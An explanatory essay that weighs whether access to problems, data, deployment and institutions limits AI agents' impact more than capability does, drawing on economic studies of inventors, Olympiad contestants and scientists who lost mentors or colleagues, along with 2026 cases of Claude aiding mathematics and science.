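# Whether access to problems, data and institutions limits the impact of highly capable AI agents

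## What does it mean for access, and not ability, to limit impact?

In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved several open problems in mathematics. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had worked out with the company's model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step by computer the next day. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

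Meanwhile, output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average the bureau had earlier reported for the current business cycle.

AI systems may have limited impact because they are still not good enough at the work that fills most of an economy. Or they may be good enough at much of it but lack access to questions worth answering, records they are allowed to read, permission to act, or organisations that use what they produce. Economists have long asked the same question about talented people, whose achievements may depend as much on access as on ability.

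The contrast between mathematics and productivity cannot settle whether access limits impact, partly because a theorem is unlikely to raise output per hour within the year. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, discussed a large batch of AI-generated results that OpenAI released in October. He knew of no direct practical implications of any of them. One result is a method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic operation in signal processing, that slightly improves on the familiar running time, but Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon. Practical value would come later, once mathematicians had understood the new ideas and begun to build on them.

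### Capability, impact and the steps between

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a company's software. Its capability is what it can do when it has everything the task needs. Its impact is the change it causes in the world, good or bad, such as a proof that mathematicians accept, a drug that a regulator approves, higher output per hour, or a hospital network that stops working after an attack. An access limit is a shortfall in impact that more access would remove without any gain in capability.

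Test scores are a better measure of capability than of impact, because test builders supply the question, the files and a way to mark the answer. Outside the test, somebody has to find all three, and the result has to be one that somebody cares about.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on this gap in *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that people can use) and adoption, and argue that each runs at its own speed. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention, begins only with adoption. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example. Large language models are the method, a code editor with built-in AI is the product, individuals making simple apps for themselves are the early adopters,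 and a world that has adapted might have software tailored to each person. A sequel, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, concludes that many limits on AI systems' power lie outside the systems themselves, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

Their chain traces a technology over years. To see what one agent lacks at one task, a different division is more useful.

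### Four kinds of access

Take an imagined agent that proposes a drug for a rare disease, and suppose that it is very good at chemistry and biology.

An agent working on a rare disease first needs a question. Someone has to choose that disease over a more common one and define success: which fault in the cell to correct, by how much, and with what side effects. This is problem access: whether an agent is given, or can find, problems that are worth solving and stated clearly enough to work on. Even in mathematics, such problems are not supplied automatically. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of questions, some of them ambiguous, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom gathered them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each unclear one (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that good open problems could become scarce even though there are infinitely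 many possible problems, much as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. Anyone can ask for a very remote digit of pi, for example, but the answer would teach nobody anything.

The agent also needs patients' genetic sequences, their medical histories and measurements of how the disease unfolds. Data access is whether an agent can read the observations a task depends on, or have someone produce them. Some of these observations may be in databases that hospitals keep closed because of the law or their own caution. Others may not exist because nobody has taken the sample. Signed approval can be enough to give the agent access to a closed database, but producing a missing measurement takes a laboratory and perhaps months of work.

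Deployment access concerns who may use a model, and which tools, accounts and permissions the agent has. A patients' charity might be unable to get the strongest model if its maker practises staged access, which means releasing a model or an ability first, or only, to vetted users. Even with the model, the charity's agent could name a promising compound but get no further without permission to order assays, the laboratory tests that show whether a compound acts on its target. A shortage of computers can prevent people from using a model as effectively as a refusal can. In a 2026 analysis of AI as a system of connected parts, the consultancy McKinsey cites a case from October 2025 in which Microsoft had AI chips that it could not deploy because it lacked data-centre space with power.

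Even if the assays go well, a regulator still has to judge the evidence, a manufacturer has to make the compound, and clinics have to diagnose the patients and prescribe it. Institutional uptake is whether firms, laboratories, regulators and professions act on what an agent produces and reorganise to use it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on assessments of AI systems in poorer countries, gives the example of a model that predicts landslides. The model is only as useful as the state's ability to get a warning from a dashboard to a village and to rescue people afterwards. MIT FutureTech's *Real reasons AI gains are slow* (2026) reports a similar point about business from Neil Thompson of MIT. Thompson thinks the biggest hurdle is embedding models in everyday operations, and compares it to broadband, which costs little to bring within a mile of a house but a great deal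 to bring inside.

In the drug example, a failure at any of the four points leaves patients no better off. Real projects often face several obstacles at once. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) examines two public-sector cases in which technically promising systems had problems with approvals, data access, staffing and fit with existing work. Evaluating the model alone would not have revealed these problems. Such an evaluation does not establish, for example, whether the agencies involved can legally share the data the system needs. Two cases cannot show how common this is, but they show that a system can pass its technical tests and still stall.

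### A test for telling access from ability

We can find out whether access or ability is holding impact back by comparing the effect of giving the same model wider access with the effect of giving a better model the same access. The change that adds more impact points to the tighter limit.

Suppose laboratories and clinics can finish testing ten of the agent's candidate drugs a year, and a reform would let them finish fifty. The number of working drugs found each year is the number of candidates tested multiplied by the share that work.

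| Share of candidates that work | Drugs a year with 10 tested | Drugs a year with 50 tested | Gain from wider testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 40% | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 100% | 10 | 50 | 40 |

With the weakest model and ten tests as the starting point, the reform adds 0.8 of a drug a year, while switching to a model that gets 20 percent of its candidates right adds 1.8, so ability is the tighter limit. Once that better model is in use, switching to its successor, which gets 40 percent right, adds two drugs a year, while the reform adds eight. Access is then the tighter limit, although the laboratories have not changed.

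Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes extra units of the other more valuable. Here, better models and more testing each raise the value of the other. Whether access or ability limits impact more can therefore change over time. The main limit may have shifted between the models of 2024 and those of 2026, from access to ability or the reverse. Finding that one is the main limit at a given time doesn't show that the other is unimportant.

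Which change adds more also depends on how large each change is. If the second model had reached only 4 percent, it would have added 0.2 of a drug, and the reform would have added more from the start. "A better model" and "forty more tests" have no common unit, so a fair comparison uses changes that people could actually make over the same period or for the same money. Many arguments about AI's effects instead compare a huge gain in intelligence with institutions that stay the same, or a major reform with a model that never improves.

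Widening one kind of access may achieve little if another is nearly as limited. A bottleneck is a step that other steps cannot replace, so its pace limits the whole process. Clearing one bottleneck tends to reveal the next. In McKinsey's account of electrification, the first difficulty was generating enough power and the next was building the grid, and the large productivity gains came only after manufacturers redesigned their factories around the electric motor. An experiment that gave factories more electricity and nothing else would have made electricity look unimportant. Similarly, opening a hospital's records to an agent may do nothing until someone also pays for assays, but that would not show the records were unnecessary.

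Nobody runs this comparison cleanly across a whole economy, so writers look for comparisons that arise naturally. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a study of AI in large companies, argues that because nearly everyone can now buy the same leading models, differences in results must come from differences in absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply knowledge from outside. It also cites an older framework from management research, which holds that a superior technology in an unprepared organisation does worse than an inferior one in a prepared organisation. The inference is reasonable but too strong, because companies also give the models different tasks, and one model can be excellent at writing code and poor at negotiating with suppliers. A well-organised firm may therefore get disappointing results because the model cannot do the task it was given. Ruling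 this out would require comparing firms that do the same work, or following a single firm as its access widened.

A deeper difficulty is that ability can sometimes substitute for access. A more capable agent might predict from a compound's structure what a weaker one would need an assay to discover. It might also find its own problems, or need fewer patients' records. In such cases either more access or a better model would remove the shortfall, and the test shows which helps more. Aaronson allows for this possibility in mathematics, where people could also hand the understanding and application of new ideas to AI models, though Aaronson would rather keep human understanding at the centre.

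People disagree about how far this can go. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important obstacles are external and that better design does not remove them. They oppose the view that a sufficiently intelligent system would overcome whatever stood between it and its effects. The drug example partly supports each side. A good enough prediction may well replace an assay, but a regulator that requires a trial in patients will require it however good the prediction is, until somebody changes the rule. Capable models also make the dispute easier to settle, because when a model is too weak for a job, its lack of effect reveals little about institutions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* treats capability thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for impact, and accepts that crossing them will test its claims about outside barriers much more severely.

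### Delaying, capping and steering

People who say that access limits AI can mean that limited access delays AI's impact, caps it, or determines who has that impact. These claims are independent, but evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

If access delays impact, the full effect still arrives, but later. This is the main claim of *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects transformative effects over decades. The essay disclaims knowledge of what lies beyond the world it describes, so it does not say that impact stops at some level. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) gives one reason to expect delay, which is that finance, infrastructure, technical ability, organisations and government move at different speeds. Slow adoption today supports a claim of delay, but it cannot support the stronger claim of a permanent ceiling, because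 the two look alike in the early years.

If access caps impact, neither waiting nor a better model helps while access stays the same. In the bottom row of the table, even an agent that is never wrong yields only ten drugs a year, because it gets only ten tests. Forecasting may be a real example. Narayanan and Kapoor conjecture that trained human forecasters are already close to the smallest possible error in predicting events such as elections, which would leave a more intelligent system almost nothing to gain from the same polls. They point out that better polls would reduce that minimum error.

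Whether a limit counts as a delay or a cap can depend on whether one considers a fixed set of candidates or a continuing supply. Suppose the agent has a hundred good candidates waiting, and ten can be tested each year. If it proposes no more, all of them will be tested within a decade, so the limit is a delay. If it keeps proposing a hundred a year, the backlog keeps growing, and the limit caps the number tested at ten a year. A delay can also last so long that the difference stops mattering to anyone alive. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the evident drawbacks.

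Steering affects how the gains from AI are distributed, and it can happen without any delay or cap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* argues that control over computing power, data, models and access to markets affects who collects those gains. It adds that whether AI assists workers or replaces them depends on the choices of organisations and the incentives that institutions create, not on anything inherent in the technology. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) hypothesises that research institutions with middling AI expertise, rather than those with the most, get the largest return in citations from drawing on AI research. Institutions with less expertise may use the ideas superficially, and those with the most may write papers that matter mostly to other AI specialists.

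For the patients in the example, steering may be the limit that matters. A drug company with sole use of the agent could direct it to common conditions with large markets. The agent might produce as many drugs as before, just as quickly, but none for the rare disease.

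## How much does a talented person's output depend on exposure, mentors and problems?

Talented people usually have better access to mentors and problems. Strong students get into strong universities, where they meet good supervisors, and their later success may owe as much to their own ability as to the universities. Comparing well-connected scientists with isolated ones therefore can't show how much the connections contributed. Economists have instead studied events that changed people's access for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as a war, a purge of professors or a sudden death, and measured how their output changed.

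Access can affect whether someone enters a field, how much good work they do in it, and which problems they take on. A large effect on one of these doesn't imply a large effect on another. A physicist who loses touch with foreign colleagues may publish less without leaving physics, and a gifted child who has never met an engineer may become a very productive lawyer. Whether access affects AI agents in the same ways is a separate question.

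### Entry

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked US patent records to tax records and identified 1.2 million inventors, defined as anyone listed on a patent or patent application. They also had parents' incomes for people born between 1980 and 1984. In this group, eight of every thousand children from the richest 1 percent of families had become inventors by 2014, ten times the rate among children from the poorer half. The pattern was much the same for the most heavily cited patents, so the children of rich parents were not merely filing more trivial ones.

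A gap like that could come from differences in ability. To check, Bell and colleagues matched maths scores to later patents for about 430,000 children in New York City's public schools. Among children from the top fifth of families by income, 1.93 per thousand became inventors, compared with 0.52 per thousand of the rest. The researchers reweighted the poorer children so that their third-grade scores, from about the age of eight, had the same distribution as the richer children's. This raised the poorer group's rate to 0.96 per thousand, closing 31 percent of the gap. Reweighting by eighth-grade scores instead closed 48 percent.

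Ability's true share could be higher or lower than 31 percent. It could be higher because a maths test at eight is an imperfect measure of inventive talent, and lower because eight years of family life have already shaped the score. The figure also describes a gap of less than fourfold within one city's public schools, not the tenfold national gap, and the whole school sample contains only 452 inventors. The rise between third and eighth grade may occur because poorer children fall behind as they grow up, which is the explanation Bell and colleagues favour, but they concede that later tests may simply measure ability better.

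Family income seems to affect who becomes an inventor mainly before college. At the ten colleges whose students were most likely to become inventors, 7.1 percent of students from the richest 1 percent of families did so, compared with 4.0 percent of those from the poorer half. The gap is less than two to one, though the poorer students who reach such colleges are an unusual group.

The best evidence that surroundings affect whether a child becomes an inventor comes from families that moved. Bell and colleagues found that children who moved to an area with many inventors gained more the younger they were when they arrived, as we would expect if growing up among inventors makes a child more likely to invent. The comparison assumes that families who make a given move early resemble those who make it late in whatever else affects inventing, but not that families choose their destinations at random.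 Bell and colleagues estimate that moving a child from an area at the 25th percentile for inventors, such as New Orleans, to one at the 75th percentile, such as Austin, raises the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37 percent. Since inventors are rare, that comes to about one extra inventor for every 2,200 children.

Bell and colleagues also estimate that about 75 percent of the correlation between an area's patenting and its children's later inventing is a causal effect of the area. This figure concerns differences between places. They did not estimate how much of the gap between rich and poor families comes from exposure, leaving that to later work. Their assumption about early and late movers also relies on earlier research into children's earnings. When they made a stricter check by comparing siblings within a family, they got similar estimates, but these were too imprecise to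 be statistically significant.

In their best-known claim, Bell and colleagues infer that a lack of exposure keeps people at every level of talent from becoming inventors, including some "lost Einsteins" who would have made important inventions. Their evidence is that inventors from poorer families, women, and Black and Hispanic inventors were no more likely than others to hold highly cited patents, and earned the same or less. If barriers kept out mainly the less talented, the inventors from these groups would be better on average than other inventors, because they would have cleared a higher bar. The inference rests on the assumption that talent is equally distributed across the groups at birth. Discrimination after entry could also explain the findings, by holding down the results of people who did clear a higher bar.

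Bell and colleagues estimate that the United States would have 4.04 times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from the bottom four-fifths of families by income invented at the same rate as white men from the top fifth. That figure assumes every gap is closed, whatever its cause, so it doesn't estimate the effect of exposure alone. They also estimate that the gender gap would shrink by about 55 percent if girls had as much contact with female inventors as boys have with male ones. The fourfold figure is better treated as a ceiling than as a forecast, because such an increase might reduce the value of each additional invention, and many of the people who would have become inventors are presumably doing other useful work.

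A child who scores well on a school test may still lack the talent to become an inventor. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) instead followed teenagers who had already shown exceptional talent by competing in the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. It counted the mathematical publications and citations up to 2015 of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Contestants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than contestants with the same score from high-income countries.

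Those percentages overstate the gap somewhat because they are regression coefficients on a logarithmic scale. A coefficient of −0.34 corresponds to a fall of about 29 percent, and −0.56 to a fall of about 43 percent. The converted figures are still approximate, because Agarwal and Gaule added one to every count to include people who had published nothing.

Because the estimate includes people who never became mathematicians, it combines the effect of leaving mathematics with that of publishing less in it. The doctorate figures help to separate the two. Among contestants from high-income countries, 26 percent earned a PhD in mathematics. The rate for contestants from low-income countries with the same scores was about 15 percentage points lower, or nearly three-fifths lower. Their average on the logged publication measure was lower by only a slightly larger proportion. If the mathematicians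 from poor countries had published far less than their peers, that gap would have been much larger. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from people who never became mathematicians.

It is unclear, as Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge, why contestants from poorer countries had worse outcomes than equally high scorers from richer ones. They may have cared less about mathematics itself and more about using a medal to get into a university. They may have trained harder for the contest, in which case an equal score would indicate less underlying ability. They may also have left for better-paid careers, although Agarwal and Gaule found no clear sign that they went into other academic subjects or visible industry jobs more often. The study therefore establishes the difference in outcomes but doesn't show that poor access caused it.

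It also leaves out anyone who never reached the competition. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but supplied 48 percent of the contestants and 64 percent of the gold medallists. This is one reason Agarwal and Gaule regard their estimates as a lower bound on the disadvantage of coming from a poor country.

### Productivity

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most professors. By the end of 1934, universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3 percent. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen and Berlin five of thirteen, while many departments lost nobody because they employed nobody the law covered. The expelled professors were also unusually good, having received nearly half of the citations to recent work by German mathematicians.

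Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the expulsions to study how good professors affect their doctoral students. The data cover all 690 people who took a mathematics PhD at a German university between 1923 and 1938, including their later careers, some of which lasted into the 1980s. Waldinger measured a department's quality by the citations to its professors' papers, and compared the change in students' results at departments damaged by the expulsions with the change elsewhere. The table gives the effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely departments differ.

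| Outcome for doctoral students | Average | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, even though the people affected were already among the most able students in the country. About 8 percent of mathematics students at the time went on to a PhD. The effects were on entry to the profession as well as productivity, since some of the students with weaker teachers never became professors. Interpreting the effects as causal depends on the damaged and undamaged departments having been on similar paths before 1933, and Waldinger offers several checks of this. The departments did not have to be equally good, and they were not, since the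 expulsions hit the strongest ones hardest.

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts in the same purge while local colleagues were dismissed. It found no evidence that their output suffered, even when they lost a very distinguished colleague. This is the most direct evidence in the literature against the idea that talented people need other talented people around them.

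One explanation is that students depend on their department for training and introductions, which established professors already have. An earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science* reported that professors did depend strongly on the quality of their co-authors, many of whom could be in other cities. If so, working scientists depend on the people they exchange ideas with, wherever those people are.

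*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) supports this. It follows the co-authors, on US medical school faculties, of 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. The study covers 5,267 pairs of co-author and deceased scientist, and matches each co-author with a similar scientist whose own eminent collaborator had not died. After the death, co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent, with papers in more widely cited journals given more weight. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear and showed no sign of reversing, so grief is an unlikely cause.

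Part of the drop occurred because co-authors could no longer write papers with the star who had died, but their other papers declined as well. Azoulay and colleagues tested several explanations. If stars helped mainly by steering grants, co-authors of stars with links to the funding committees should have lost more, but they did not. Co-authors at the star's own institution did not lose more either, which fits Waldinger's result for German professors. Those whose research topics were closest to the star's lost the most, around 12 percent, and losses were also greater when the star's work had been heavily cited. The most likely explanation is that co-authors lost a source of ideas. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is circumstantial and that they could not rule out other explanations, such as a star's influence with journal editors.

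A 5 to 8 percent loss is small compared with the effects on German students, although the two studies measure different things. Established scientists usually have other collaborators. The First World War gives some idea of what happens when people lose a whole body of knowledge instead of one colleague.

In 1914 the scientific world split between the Allies and the Central Powers. Foreign journals arrived months late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, analysed papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 and found that the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent, relative to citations of work from home. Scientists went on citing the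 other side's pre-war papers about as readily as before, which suggests that they hadn't seen the new papers, rather than that they had read them and refused to cite them.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect of losing access to enemy research by comparing fields that had relied on the enemy's best work with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists had depended on foreign work and American biologists on domestic work. Both groups were in the same country during the same war, so the general disruption should cancel out. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists cut off from the enemy's frontier research also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Leaving out chemists, who did most of the weapons research, did not change the main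 result.

Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of research lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. Access to a lot of knowledge is therefore a poor substitute for access to the right part of it. Iaria and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle has since shifted from getting hold of papers, which is now easy, to working out which of the millions published each year are at the frontier.

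### Problem choice

The US patent office sorts inventions into 445 narrow classes, with separate ones for amplifiers and antennas. Bell and colleagues used these classes to see whether children's surroundings affect what they invent. Among the children of inventors, nearly 1 in 1,000 patented in the same class as their father, while fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 patented in the most closely related class. Talent may well run in families, but an inherited talent for modulators would probably extend to oscillators, so the gap is more likely to come from exposure.

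The same pattern appeared outside the family. Children whose parents held no patents tended to patent in the same classes as their fathers' co-workers, and the association was 85 percent weaker for even the ten most similar classes. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computers, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent in medical devices. Girls who grew up where women patented in a field were more likely to patent in it later, while patenting by local men made no detectable difference to girls.

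Good schools or a general enthusiasm for science cannot easily explain effects this specific. The effects could come from contacts, role models or practical knowledge of one technology, which Bell and colleagues do not try to separate. This pattern alone shows only that exposure affects what inventors work on. The evidence that exposure also makes people more likely to become inventors comes from the families who moved.

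Researchers' choice of problems depends on data and property rights as well as on people. Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing human DNA. When Celera sequenced a gene first, it held intellectual property over the sequence for up to two years, until the public project sequenced the same gene and placed it in the public domain. The economist Heidi Williams (2013) estimated in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 percent. The shortfall persisted after the restriction ended.

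Williams's estimate can be read as causal only if Celera's genes were as promising as the others to begin with. It also covers only work on particular genes. A scientist who avoided a Celera gene may have studied another one, in which case science as a whole lost less than 20 to 30 percent. Azoulay and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, since another circle of researchers may grow as the circle around a star scientist who has died shrinks.

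Influences on which problems people choose therefore steer their work more clearly than they delay or cap it. An engineer who designs amplifiers because a neighbour did may be just as useful as one who designs antennas. Value is lost when someone neglects a more valuable problem, and none of these studies measures how often that happens.

### Why talent and access both matter

Olympiad scores also predict who will do well in mathematics decades later, even among contestants who have all qualified for a world competition. Agarwal and Gaule found that each additional point was associated with 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations, and that points on the hardest problems predicted later success best. A gold medallist with a doctorate in mathematics was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as a typical PhD graduate of a top-ten department.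 That ratio is imprecise because only about ten of the contestants won a Fields Medal, but higher scores were associated with greater success on every measure they examined.

Agarwal and Gaule, though, use "talent" to mean problem-solving ability in the late teens, whether innate or the result of practice. Some of that ability probably comes from earlier access to good teachers.

Measured ability also predicts invention in Finland, where Philippe Aghion and co-authors used results from the army's entrance exam. Agarwal and Gaule describe the correlation between visuospatial scores and becoming an inventor as significant but relatively weak. Because inventors are so rare, a weak correlation is poor evidence that ability matters little. About two in every thousand young Americans in the study by Bell and colleagues became inventors. Even if all of them had come from the most able tenth of the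 population, the correlation between belonging to that tenth and becoming an inventor would be only about 0.13. The Finnish research also found gaps by family background similar to the American ones.

Output may be closer to ability multiplied by access than to a fixed amount of success divided between them. If so, both can matter a great deal, and evidence that talent matters isn't evidence that access doesn't. Suppose a strong scientist writes ten papers and a weaker one writes one, and each loses 30 percent of their output when the foreign journals stop arriving. The strong scientist loses three papers, ten times the weaker one's loss of 0.3.

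Iaria and colleagues found a difference of about this size. Scientists of above-median productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, from reduced access to foreign research as those below the median. Access was therefore worth more to the better scientists, which makes talent and access complements in the same sense as better models and more laboratory tests. The result doesn't show that better scientists were proportionally more dependent on foreign research, since equal percentage losses could also produce it.

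In the New York schools, too, ability and exposure seem to have produced many inventors only in combination. In the top fifth of families by income, children with high maths scores were much more likely to become inventors than those with low scores. In the other families, a high score made little difference. Among children in the top 5 percent for maths, those from the richer group were more than twice as likely to become inventors as the rest. Bell and colleagues conclude that efforts to increase exposure would have the most effect on children in the top tenth for maths, and rather little on the others.

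Whether ability or opportunity matters more to output depends on which varies more within the group being compared. Among people with similar opportunities, for example, ability will account for most of the remaining differences. The Olympiad data are unusual in that both vary widely, which allows a rough comparison of their effects. In Agarwal and Gaule's regressions, coming from a low-income country instead of a high-income one is associated with the same reduction in publications as scoring about 12 points lower, slightly more than the standard deviation of 11 points. The figure for citations is almost identical. On average, then, a contestant from a low-income country with a perfect score of 42 went on to publish about as much as a contestant from a high-income country who had scored 30.

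## Do AI agents depend on access in the way talented people do?

A child who never meets an engineer may never think of becoming one. An AI model doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't choose a career and its makers train it on much of what engineers have published. But a newly hired engineer can ask a colleague why an odd rule exists, sign a contract or walk into a laboratory, while an AI agent can do these things only if somebody arranges it. How agents compare with people therefore depends on whether the question is about entry into a field, productivity or choice of problems.

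### Entry

Each person who enters a field takes years to learn it. When a company trains a model on a body of work, every copy of the model has learned it, so the company can assign hundreds of copies to a problem without recruiting and training hundreds of people. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that around 950 agents searched a massive DNA database.

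Copies of a model also share whatever its training left out or played down. People who grow up in different places tend to invent different things, as the patent records showed, but 950 copies of one model all have the same background. Rahaman (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, argues that language models asked for new ideas mostly recombine the most heavily studied parts of the literature. Rahaman's method breaks 16,068 papers on language models into small conceptual units, then looks for coherent combinations that no existing group of researchers is well placed to propose. Its ideas were more varied than those from leading models and did at least as well in blind comparisons of quality. Some of the narrowness therefore seems to come from how people ask models for ideas, and a better method can reduce it without new access.

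A model's training data also stops at a certain date. Without a search tool, an agent is cut off from later work, much like the wartime scientists whose foreign journals stopped arriving, though a search tool is a simple remedy. Experience on the job is harder to share, because copies of a model start with only what it learned in training. If one copy spends a week learning how a particular office works, the other copies know nothing about it until somebody saves the lessons where they can read them, or trains the next model on them.

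### Productivity

*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes the knowledge a software agent lacks when it starts work inside a company. In open-source projects, most of the relevant knowledge is in the code or in the public text that models learn from. A company has its own naming conventions, release procedures and legal rules, and often nobody has written down the reasons for them. The agent guesses and breaks a convention, someone corrects it, and it breaks another. Bakal, who works at Yahoo, points out that new engineers go through the same cycle for weeks or months, taking up their senior colleagues' time. More training on public text won't help the agent or the engineer, because the missing knowledge is private.

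Yahoo's engineers now have 87 packages of instructions for agents on how the company does particular jobs. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. This result is encouraging, although it relies on the engineers' own estimates. It doesn't support Bakal's stronger claim that model capability is not the bottleneck, because the survey did not compare the instructions with a better model.

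Giving an agent more to read can make it perform worse. Bakal cites one study in which files of background instructions cut agents' running time by 28 percent, but another in which such files lowered the share of tasks completed and raised costs by over 20 percent. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so irrelevant material uses up room needed for the task.

Data raises similar problems. Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* that in most real applications, collecting suitable data is often harder than building the model. Someone tracking pollution has to reconcile satellite images with ground sensors and with agency reports in incompatible formats. Someone predicting breakdowns in an old factory may find few sensors, bad logs, and safety rules that limit when and where anyone can take measurements. Because this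 is a position paper, it illustrates the difficulty but doesn't measure how common it is.

In one example, a healthcare agent fills in missing blood-pressure readings with the population average. It doesn't know that how often readings are missing depends on how ill the patients are, and the resulting model underestimates the risk of death. A nurse on the ward might have explained in a sentence why the readings were missing. A more capable agent might suspect that the gaps meant something, but to be sure it would still need to ask the nurse or see other records from the ward.

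Agents differ from people more sharply in equipment and legal standing. An agent has no hands, and it generally can't hold a medical licence or own the account it pays from, so it relies on people and companies for these. A talented newcomer often starts without a licence or an account too, but can get them in their own name and keep them when changing jobs.

### Problem choice

Scientists get their problems partly from their upbringing, supervisors and colleagues, while an AI agent usually gets them from whoever gives it instructions, so its output depends on what that person knows. In 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, publicly challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old subfield, the mathematics of particle collisions. Physicists knew in principle how to do the calculation, but it seemed too large to carry out. *Yes, Claude can do Nine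 Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Claude met the challenge about a month later. Von Hippel had once tried something similar and wanted a problem that was hard in a familiar way, a criterion that someone without that experience could not have used.

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz has tried two ways of choosing problems for Claude. In *Vibe physics*, he described supervising it closely, like a graduate student, on a problem in particle theory. They produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, but only after more than 110 drafts, and Schwartz found that judging whether the work was right required expert knowledge. Several months later, in *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) described letting the model look for problems that suited it.

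The fullest retelling of Schwartz's work with Claude is a Chinese article, DeepTech深科技's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026). Schwartz calls a problem "Claude-shaped" when one field is stuck on it and another already has the method. Claude suits such problems because it knows something about every field, reads quickly and writes good code.

Schwartz began in his own field, with the difficult integrals that physicists use to connect theories with the results of particle colliders. One can sometimes solve such an integral without calculating it directly, by listing the forms the answer might take and then using physical constraints and a few extremely precise numerical values to rule out all but one. The necessary knowledge was scattered across mathematics, physics and computer science. Anyone can check an answer digit by digit on a laptop. Claude gathered existing methods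 into a toolkit called BootLoops and wrote others itself. Claude tended to stay with the simplest class of functions until Schwartz pushed it towards a harder one. Within weeks they had solved 30 integrals, 15 of them for the first time.

Claude then found that a large family of these integrals has the same form as an integral statisticians use to compare models of count data. Similar integrals appear throughout ecology and genetics, where researchers usually approximate them by random sampling. Over three months, Schwartz and 19 collaborators worked through about 400 candidate problems and completed 36 manuscripts in 18 fields.

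Outside physics, though, Schwartz could no longer tell which results mattered. Nearly all the specialists he asked said the mathematics was sound but the result was not very interesting.

One case concerned the neutral theory of biodiversity, which says that luck alone might explain why some tree species in a forest spread and others die out. In 2005 Rampal Etienne derived an equation that allowed an exact test, but for twenty years nobody solved it for a large real dataset. Claude solved it for Barro Colorado Island in Panama, the most closely studied tropical forest in the world, and found that the mix of species was changing 4.5 times as fast as the theory allows. James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, admired the method but expected most ecologists to be unimpressed, because they already knew that luck couldn't explain everything. He suggested subtracting the part that luck does explain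 and studying the remainder, where competition and natural selection would show up. That led to a simple model of how trees live and die, which fits the Panama data well. The team is now trying it on other forests.

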